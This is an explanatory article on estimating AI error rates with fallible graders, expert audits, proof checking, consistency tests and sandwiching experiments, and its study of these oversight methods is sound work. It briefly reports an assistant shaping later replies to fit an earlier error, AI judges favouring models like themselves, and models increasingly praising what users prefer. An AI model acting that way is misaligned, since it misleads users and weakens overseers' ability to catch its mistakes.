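Software engineers have used capture–recapture to decide when to stop inspecting a document for defects. When inspectors find mostly different defects, many more probably remain. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment (2014)* says that a suitable estimate needs at least four inspectors, which is a practical obstacle when inspectors are expensive experts.

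With more inspectors, estimates also no longer have to assume that all bugs are equally easy to find or that all testers are equally good. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting (2018)* describes versions that drop either assumption or both. None of them can count errors that no tester would ever find.

*A Data Quality Metric (DQM) (2016)* applies a related technique to errors in data sets, using the work of many checkers who may each miss some. When errors are rare, it is hard to choose a sample that represents them well and then find every error in it. This is the paper's reason for using the technique, and it also applies to expert audits of AI.

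Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this kind for the AI errors that users miss. The closest work is *SENECA (2026)*, which estimates the total probability of answers that have not yet appeared in a small sample and uses such estimates to detect model responses that are likely to be wrong. This could help find errors, but it does not count the ones people overlooked.

A developer could try this method by treating user reports as one search and an expert audit as the other, but few errors would turn up in both. Users of Model A report 1% of errors, so experts would have to find about 2,000 errors to include 20 that users had also reported. At an error rate of 6%, they would have to read more than 33,000 answers, about 12 times as many as the journalists graded in the whole news audit. Reading the reported answers first would not help, because the experts' search has to be independent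 of the reports.

Automated graders could easily read that many answers, but their false alarms would distort the estimate. Comparing two graders would also underestimate the total number of errors if both tend to miss the same ones.

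## Can a fallible checker give a trustworthy error rate?

A checker that makes mistakes can still give an accurate error rate if researchers know how often it makes them. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and researchers now apply it to automated graders. It also works for human checkers if someone has measured their mistakes.

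### Correcting for misses and false alarms

A checker's flags include errors it caught and correct claims it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how to get the Rogan–Gladen formula by solving this equation for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

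Suppose a grader flags 10% of claims, catches 80% of errors and passes 95% of correct claims. The true error rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 6.7%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 67 are wrong and the grader flags 53 of them. It also flags about 47 of the 933 correct claims, which brings the total to 100.

An error rate that isn't corrected for the checker's mistakes can be too high or too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of an AI judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its misses and false alarms cancel out when 25% of answers are wrong. If more are wrong, the uncorrected rate is too low, and if fewer are wrong, it is too high.

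The same judge also makes improvements look smaller. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the flagged rate falls only from 16% to 13%, so a developer would see a drop of less than a fifth even though errors had halved.

### Low error rates depend on specificity

False alarms matter most when errors are rare, because there are more correct claims to flag by mistake. Suppose 1% of 100,000 claims are wrong, and a grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 800 of the 1,000 errors and 990 of the 99,000 correct claims, so about 55% of its flags are false alarms. The table shows the results at other levels of specificity.

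| Specificity | Flagged rate (true rate 1%) | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.75% | 86% |
| 98% | 2.78% | 71% |
| 99% | 1.79% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 0.90% | 11% |

Sensitivity makes much less difference here. If the grader with 99% specificity caught only 60% of errors, the flagged rate would fall from 1.79% to 1.59%.

Published error rates are now so low that a grader's false alarms can account for much or all of them. OpenAI's grader reportedly marked 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims wrong. If the grader catches 80% of errors, the true rate is 1% if it never flags a correct claim, 0.4% if it flags 0.5% of correct claims, and zero if it flags 0.8% of them. Readers cannot tell which is closest. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 75% agreement between its grader and people, but that figure does not separate missed errors from false alarms.

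Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of expert work. With 200 claims that experts have confirmed as correct, researchers can estimate a specificity of 99% only to within about 1.4 percentage points. To get within 0.2 points, they would need about 9,500 such claims. By checking about the same number of claims, experts could estimate a 1% error rate directly with the same precision.

If the estimate of specificity is too low, the formula can give a negative error rate. For example, with a flagged rate of 0.8%, an estimated specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 80%, the estimated true rate is −0.25%.

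Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty about the judge in the margin of error. In one of their examples, about 200 expert-labelled answers are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. The judge in that example passes 30% of the answers, the same share it would pass if every answer were wrong, so the corrected accuracy is zero. The interval is narrow partly because it cannot extend below zero, which makes the example a poor guide to most uses.

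In the earlier example with a corrected rate of 6.7%, testing the checker on 100 wrong claims and 100 correct ones would leave a range of roughly 1% to 12%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from specificity, so researchers would do better to test more correct claims. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten claims of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. Here, about 23 wrong claims and 177 correct ones would narrow the range to between about 2% and 11%.

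### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers can also correct a grader's rate without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that adjusts a large machine-graded sample by means of a smaller one that experts have checked. For an error rate, it works like this:

1. The grader checks a large sample of claims and flags 10%.
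2. Experts check 500 claims drawn at random from the same traffic and find that 7% are wrong.
3. The grader checks the same 500 claims and flags 11%.
4. The grader's rate on those claims was 4 points too high, so the researchers subtract 4 points from its rate on the large sample.

corrected rate = 10% − (11% − 7%) = 6%

The corrected rate is lower than the experts' 7% because the grader flagged a larger share of the 500 claims than of the large sample. This suggests the 500 happened to contain slightly more errors than usual.

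The precision of the result depends on how often the grader and the experts disagree about individual claims. Suppose the grader flagged 55 of the 500 claims and the experts found 35 errors, 30 of which the grader had also flagged. The grader then raised 25 false alarms and missed 5 errors. If the large sample contains 100,000 claims, the possible estimates are:

| Method | Estimated error rate | Margin of error (95%) |
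|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 10% | ±0.2 points |
| Experts alone | 7% | ±2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6% | ±2.1 points |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 6.5% | ±1.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.8% | ±2.6 points |

The margin for the grader alone is small only because it doesn't include the grader's mistakes. All the margins are also calculated as if claims were independent. Claims in the same response may be wrong together, so 500 claims from 60 responses would give a less precise estimate than 500 claims from 500 responses.

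The basic method's margin of error here is hardly narrower than the experts' alone, and with a worse grader it would be wider than theirs. If the grader had flagged only 20 of the 35 errors and raised 35 false alarms, the margin would be ±2.8 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adjusting how much weight to give the grader. In the example, it starts from the experts' 7% and subtracts only about half of the one-point difference between the grader's two rates.

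The experts' sample has to be random. Suppose the experts instead checked claims from user-flagged conversations, 30% of which were wrong. A grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would mark 27.5% of these claims as wrong, 2.5 points too few. If it marked 10% of claims in ordinary traffic as wrong, prediction-powered inference would add the 2.5 points and estimate an error rate of 12.5%, although the true rate was 6.7%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 6.7%, as long as the grader was equally good at catching errors in both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. However, users tend to flag the errors that are easiest to see, so the grader may well catch a larger share of errors in flagged conversations than in ordinary traffic.

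The expert-checked claims also have to be new to the grader. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train a predictor and to correct it makes the predictor look too accurate and the margin of error too small. Similarly, a company that rewrites its grader's instructions until the grader agrees with the experts on 500 claims needs a new set of expert-checked claims for the correction.

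### How much expert work can a grader save?

In the example, the tuned estimate is as precise as one from experts checking about 880 claims on their own. The grader therefore saves the experts from checking about 380 claims, no matter how many it checks itself.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. With help from such a judge, experts comparing Models A and B would still need to grade at least 1,275 answers from each, instead of about 2,550.

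How far a judge reduces the number of expert labels needed depends on the correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. If the correlation is *r*, each expert label used with the judge is worth at most 1 ÷ (1 − *r*²) labels without it. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it checks, *r*² cannot exceed one half, so each expert label is worth at most two without the judge.

Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in practice. On two public tests, the savings stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. These models are old, but the mathematical limit also applies to new ones.

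A grader that can search the web has an advantage over a model that answers from memory, and Dorner and colleagues accept that savings can be much larger when checking is easier than answering. If a grader makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, for example, the limit on savings is a factor of 20. But a grader with this advantage can still make more mistakes than a very accurate model. If the model gets 99% of its claims right, a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% would judge about 98.8% of them correctly. For a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points, it would reduce the number of claims experts must check by only about a third, from roughly 9,500 to 6,200.

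High agreement with experts does not guarantee that a grader is useful either. If 6% of claims are wrong, a grader that passes every claim agrees with the experts 94% of the time and catches no errors. Dorner and colleagues calculate that if a grader agrees with experts on 90% of answers, its score for a model can be off by up to 10 points. The agreement rate would have to be above 99% to be enough on its own for ranking two models that differ by a point or two.

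A weak judge can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose the judge answers yes-or-no questions itself and marks any different answer wrong. If every model is right whenever the judge is right, a model loses marks only on questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. The most accurate model therefore loses the most marks and ranks last.

### Are the experts right?

Both corrections treat the experts' verdicts as the truth. If the experts make mistakes, the corrected rate is an estimate of the share of all claims they would reject. Suppose experts miss 10% of errors and wrongly reject 1% of correct claims. They would find an error rate of 6.3% when the true rate is 6%, which is close enough for most purposes. But if the true rate were 1%, they would find 1.9%, and checking more claims would not bring them closer to the true rate.

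Experts make mistakes even in answer keys. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented 2,500 very difficult questions for AI models, each meant to have one clear, easily verified answer. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions. About 29% had answers that published research showed to be incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only a few atoms of it and predict that it would be a solid.

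FutureHouse blamed the way the organisers chose the questions. Writers had to show that leading models got a question wrong, while reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning if it would take more than five minutes. Keeping only the questions that models get wrong can greatly increase the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys, and the models get 80% of the other 950 right. The organisers would keep 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions would rise from 5% to about 21%.

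The organisers later ran their own check on a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with the answer key about 18% of the time, or 25% if one dissenting expert counted as disagreement. If 18% of the key's answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would appear to have an error rate of 18%.

Two later projects tried to correct the exam. FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions it had vetted, and *HLE-Verified* (2026) systematically rechecked and revised the exam. The paper classifies defects by whether they are in the question, the answer or the worked solution. A wrong answer can be replaced, but a question that leaves out information needed to solve it has to be rewritten before any answer can be right.

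Experts probably make far fewer mistakes when they check ordinary claims, such as the date of an election. But MMLU, an older, easier and widely used multiple-choice test, has faulty answer keys too. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong in every one. The models' answer was right in 61.

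Unanimous disagreement from AI models is therefore a good reason to recheck a key, but it misses many wrong keys. The 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the 85 wrong keys that an earlier expert review had corrected. If that review covered all 5,406 questions, capture–recapture gives an estimate of about 158 wrong keys (85 × 63 ÷ 34), or 2.9% of the questions. The real number is probably higher, because the experts and the models are both likely to find the clearest mistakes.

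For an audit of ordinary claims, the safeguard that takes the least work is to have a second expert check every claim the first one marks wrong. When errors are rare, there are few such claims, and the second check removes false alarms, the checking mistakes that distort a low error rate most.

### When models share errors

A grader can also miss errors because it makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had built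 them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models using a different measure of similarity. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement could come from tempting wrong options, which would mislead unrelated models too, but a grader that chooses the same wrong option will miss the error whatever the reason.

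Taking a majority vote among several models does not solve the problem. In the Colombian test, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but nobody could have known which one without the answer key.

Shared errors also make judges favour some models over others. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger models. In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B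 scored 41%.

All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. The judges had no reference answers and relied on their training, so graders that search the web may be less affected. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that similarity caused the higher scores. But the finding fits the earlier result that an AI judge often preferred an answer that still contained the error.

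If a grader is better at catching one model's errors than another's, correcting both with the same sensitivity and specificity can give the wrong winner. Suppose Model B shares more of the grader's false beliefs than Model A does:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 6% | 8% |
| Sensitivity of the grader | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity of the grader | 98% | 98% |
| Flagged rate | 6.7% | 5.8% |
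| Rate corrected with Model A's figures | 6% | 4.9% |
| Rate corrected with each model's own figures | 6% | 8% |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on maths and biology questions. It summarises a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In biology, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. In one comparison, a correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models confidently picked the less accurate one.

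The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by this quality score, so a lower score magnifies the effect of any mistake in the other figures. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the score was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and correcting both with the same figures gave a worse comparison than leaving them uncorrected. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge on each model separately and reporting the results. Kim and colleagues also recommend checking each pair of model and judge against known answers. These separate checks use some of the expert labels that a shared correction would save.

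*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most existing evaluation systems either treat the judge's verdicts as true or use informal fixes, such as asking the judge several times. Its method accounts for the judge's error rates and can use different rates for different kinds of output. Separate rates would help if, for example, a judge were reliable on world news but poor on local election rules.

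### Which corrections survive shared errors

Human experts can correct for errors that the grader shares with the model by checking a random sample of the same model's claims. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 claims are wrong and the grader shares the model's mistaken beliefs about half of them. It catches the other 30 and raises no false alarms, so it reports an error rate of 3%. In a large enough sample, the experts would find a rate of 6%, and prediction-powered inference would add the missing 3 points. The Rogan–Gladen formula would also give 6%, because the experts would find that the grader's sensitivity was only 50%. The shared errors do not bias the corrected rate, but the experts have to check more claims to estimate it as precisely.

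The correction fails if a second AI model replaces the experts. Suppose the second model also catches 30 of the 60 errors, and the grader caught 25 of those. Measured against the second model, the grader seems to catch 83% of errors (25 ÷ 30) and to raise 5 false alarms, which are really errors that the second model missed. Both corrections then give 3%, half the true rate. The result looks reliable because the two models agree on most of the errors they find, but the 25 errors that both missed do not appear in the data.

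Measuring the grader on planted errors can fail in the same way. If the grader catches 90% of planted errors but only 50% of the model's own, the corrected error rate is 3.3% when the true rate is 6%. Planted errors can still reveal a bad grader, because a grader that misses obvious mistakes is unlikely to catch subtle ones.

Human experts can also adopt the grader's errors if they see its verdicts first. In the experiments with wrong AI answers, many people accepted an answer they might have rejected on their own. Experts should therefore record their verdict on each claim before they see the grader's.

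## What can be measured when experts cannot settle the answer?

Prediction-powered inference and the Rogan–Gladen formula both need experts who can tell whether a claim is right. Sometimes nobody can, at least not yet. Specialists may need months to check a new mathematical proof. If an AI system forecasts an election, advises someone to change career or writes a five-year research plan, experts will have opinions but no reference answer to compare the output with.

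When experts cannot settle the answer, researchers can still learn something about errors. They can have a computer check the logic, look for answers that contradict each other, wait to see whether later events show an answer was right, or test how well non-experts judge answers when they have help.

### Proofs a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on.

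Nobody could have read 722 manuscripts of new mathematics in a day, so the three withdrawals (0.4%) reflect only the errors someone had noticed by then, much as user reports do, and not the manuscripts' error rate. By 10 October, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call normal for mathematics at this level. If each was in a separate manuscript, the known total was 17, or 2.4%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release includes procedures for revising the papers, so the total may well keep rising as mathematicians read them. The total also depends on what is counted, since a single wrong sign caused all three withdrawals, which could therefore count as three faulty manuscripts or one error.

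The computer checks are much stronger evidence. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete certificate of correctness in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Someone writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean checks that each step follows logically from what came before. A wrong sign that broke the argument would make the check fail. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally verify every result.

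Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. Suppose a problem is about all whole numbers above 10, but the coded version mistakenly also requires them to be below 5. No such numbers exist, so the coded theorem is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof that proves nothing about the original problem. A mathematician can catch this by reading the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the coded statements matched the original problems.

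The certified share is not an accuracy rate either, because a proof without a certificate may be correct. The certified proofs are also unrepresentative of the others, because some areas of mathematics are much easier to write in Lean. To estimate the error rate of the uncertified proofs, mathematicians would have to examine a random sample of them. If they found serious mistakes in 5 out of 100, the estimate would be 5%, give or take about 4 percentage points.

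Even that would describe only the proofs OpenAI chose to publish. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI released results on 372 (9%). It considers 63% of those fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. Outsiders do not know how many wrong proofs the model produced for the rest. For some problems in an earlier set, *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement, and said the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. A mathematician who asks a model for one proof doesn't benefit from this selection and may see far more errors.

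A proof certificate settles a question better than any panel of experts could, provided the statement it proves is the right one. But it doesn't show that a result is new or important, and very few of the questions people ask a chatbot can be written in Lean.

### Contradictory answers

Two answers that contradict each other can't both be right, even if nobody knows which is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used such contradictions to find AI mistakes in chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, which a record cannot do. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the person's criminal history.

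Contradictions between a model's answers give a minimum error rate, even without an answer key. Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 yes-or-no questions in two equivalent wordings, and the two answers conflict in 80 cases. Exactly one answer in each conflicting pair is wrong, so at least 80 of the 2,000 answers, or 4%, are wrong.

The true rate can be much higher, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. The table shows what the researcher would find if 10% of the answers were wrong.

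| Chance that the second answer is wrong when the first is | Pairs that conflict | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 80% | 4% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The test finds nearly all errors when they occur at random (top row) and none when the model repeats every error (bottom row). Consistency tests are therefore good at detecting answers that change with the wording but bad at detecting errors that a model has learned firmly. They can also mislead developers comparing models, because a new model that repeats its errors more consistently will look more accurate.

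The researcher should ask each version of a question in a new chat. Bowman and colleagues warned participants in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that the AI assistant was very reluctant to contradict itself, and that after one mistake it would often shape its later replies to fit. Within a single chat, such an assistant would pass a consistency test by giving later answers that matched its error.

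The two wordings also have to be equivalent. For example, a slight change in wording gives Yazan and colleagues' question about internet access a different correct answer. A model that answered both versions correctly would therefore give two different answers, and a test that treated the wordings as equivalent would wrongly record an error.

Researchers can apply the same idea to judgements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, then asked again with the order reversed. The order should make no difference, but it shifted the probabilities the models gave by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger shifts tended to agree less often with human experts, so inconsistency can be a useful warning even on questions with no agreed answer.

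### Waiting for the outcome

Researchers can eventually check many forecasts against what happened, although a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been sound. A researcher needs many forecasts of 70% to see whether about 70% of the events happen.

Scoring forecasts as they settle can give the wrong result. Suppose a model gives each of 100 events a 50% chance of happening within five years, and 50 of them do happen, ten each year. After one year, ten events have happened and the other 90 forecasts are still open, with four years left to run. A researcher who scores only the settled forecasts will find that all ten events happened and conclude that the model was far too cautious, even though its probabilities were right. The researcher can avoid this by waiting the full five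 years for every deadline to pass.

Outcomes are a weaker test of advice, because they are available only when someone follows the advice and because bad advice often turns out well. If a chatbot tells 100 people to ignore a symptom that is dangerous in 1% of cases, about 99 of them will be fine and might well give the advice a thumbs-up.

Judging research by its later influence has similar problems. *TastyBench* tests whether AI models can predict which research approaches will be fruitful, using how quickly papers gather citations as a substitute for expert opinion. It follows citations for 15 months and includes only papers with at least 20 citations, so it leaves out ideas that other researchers ignored. Researchers can also cite a paper because it is fashionable or to point out its mistakes.

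Researchers can shorten the wait by choosing questions that an experiment can answer in a few days. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code for every model. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or last up to 120 hours. For each problem, Sherburn compared how much computing the model and the best attempt by a human expert needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

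No expert had to judge whether the model's experiments were well designed, because the scores showed how well they worked. But the method applies only to problems whose results are quick to measure. Sherburn also fixed the problems in advance, so the test leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, where the benefits of good judgement may take years to appear.

Long waits are a particular problem in AI because the models change so quickly. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In newer models, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of the findings had weakened or largely disappeared within 15 months of publication, the same length of time that *TastyBench* follows citations.

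Some of the findings that no longer hold are about easily counted errors, such as invented citations. Models have also largely stopped abandoning correct answers when a user objects. But AI judges' tendency to prefer their own output has grown stronger, as has the tendency to praise whatever the user prefers. Someone who waits a year for outcomes may learn about errors that current models no longer make and miss the ones that have replaced them.

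### Helping non-experts reach the right verdict

Another approach is to practise on questions that experts can settle. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the AI system's ability lies between that of the non-experts who judge its answers and that of the experts who know the right ones. It has three steps:

1. Researchers choose questions that experts can answer and the participants mostly cannot.
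2. Participants answer the questions with help from an AI system that is sometimes wrong.
3. Researchers compare the participants' answers with the experts' answers, which the participants have not seen.

If a method of using the AI system brings non-experts' verdicts close to those of experts, people have some reason to use the same method on questions with no expert verdict.

Bowman and colleagues gave participants a limited time to answer questions, some about a long story, with help from a chatbot. The researchers suggested that participants ask the chatbot to quote relevant passages, then search the story to check that the quotations were real. Participants could also ask for the best arguments for and against each option, or have the chatbot criticise its earlier replies. Participants using the chatbot did better than either participants or the chatbot did alone, so some of them must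 have rejected some of its wrong answers.

Overall scores don't show how good people are at catching errors, but researchers can work it out from the same data. Suppose an assistant answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and participants using it answer 80 correctly:

| | Participant right | Participant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 68 | 2 | 70 |
| Assistant wrong | 12 | 18 | 30 |
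| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Participants corrected 12 of the assistant's 30 errors, a sensitivity of 40%, and kept 68 of its 70 correct answers, a specificity of about 97%. With these two rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula can turn the share of answers that people reject into an estimated error rate.

The estimate depends on people catching the same share of errors on questions that experts cannot settle as on questions they can. That is doubtful, because errors on harder questions are probably harder to see. If people reject 10% of the assistant's answers to questions that experts cannot settle, a sensitivity of 40% implies an error rate of about 19%, while a sensitivity of 20% implies about 41%. A sandwiching experiment can't show which sensitivity is right, although researchers could look for a decline in sensitivity by repeating the experiment with increasingly difficult questions.

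The experts' answers may also be wrong, as many answer keys are. If an AI system becomes better than the experts, they can no longer supply reliable answers for the test.

### When experts disagree

For some work, the best available standard is what experienced people prefer. Baig and colleagues built the TASTE benchmark on that basis. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 research proposals written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in those scores.

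The best model in the test, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. The other models did no better than chance, and Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance, given a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points either way.

Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance, so the 60% should not be read as a 40% error rate. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements made with strong confidence, and was higher still when the scores were at least two points apart. The 77% therefore describes the clearest cases. Baig and colleagues report 83% from a stricter calculation, limited to the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

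Disagreement between experts limits how low a measured error rate can go. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and two experts each find it with probability *p*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If two experts are each right 80% of the time, they agree 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04). A model that was always right would match one expert's labels only 80% of the time, so it would seem to have a 20% error rate.

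| Agreement between experts | How often each expert is right | Apparent error rate of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 38% |
| 68% | 80% | 20% |
| 77% | 87% | 13% |
| 83% | 91% | 9% |

Under these assumptions, Fable 5's 60% agreement would mean it was right about 64% of the time. The assumptions favor the experts. If the experts share a mistaken view, they will agree more often without being right more often, and a model with the better view will score lower as a result.

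The reasons for disagreement also matter. Baig and colleagues classified them from transcripts of the researchers' discussions:

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
| One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They had different expectations about what would work | 23% |
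| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

More careful reading could resolve the disagreements caused by misreading, and an experiment might resolve those about what would work. But the 21% of disagreements that were about priorities may have no right answer against which to judge a model. If one researcher cares more about novelty and another about feasibility, neither has made a factual error.

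The researchers might have settled some of the others with more time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that they had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and objected that the models could not search the web. The published schedule supports the ten-minute figure, so the low agreement doesn't show that experts would still disagree if they had a week.

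Fable 5 may also have used a different standard from the researchers. It agreed with them on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different prompts. Its agreement averaged 60% overall, so it must have agreed on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same prompt. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models still gave this too much weight. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models' agreement with the researchers on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

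This helps explain why Sherburn found a model outperforming experts at research while TASTE found models far behind them. The two studies used different tasks and different standards. Sherburn measured whether experiments produced results, while TASTE measured whether models shared researchers' preferences, and a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

An auditor who cannot resolve every disagreement can still report how many claims are in dispute. Suppose three experts check 1,000 claims in an AI-written report. They all reject 30, all accept 870, and disagree about 100. If their unanimous verdicts are right, the claim-level error rate is between 3% and 13%. If 20 of the disputes are about priorities instead of facts, the auditor should leave those claims out, which gives a range of 3.1% to 11.2% for the remaining 980.
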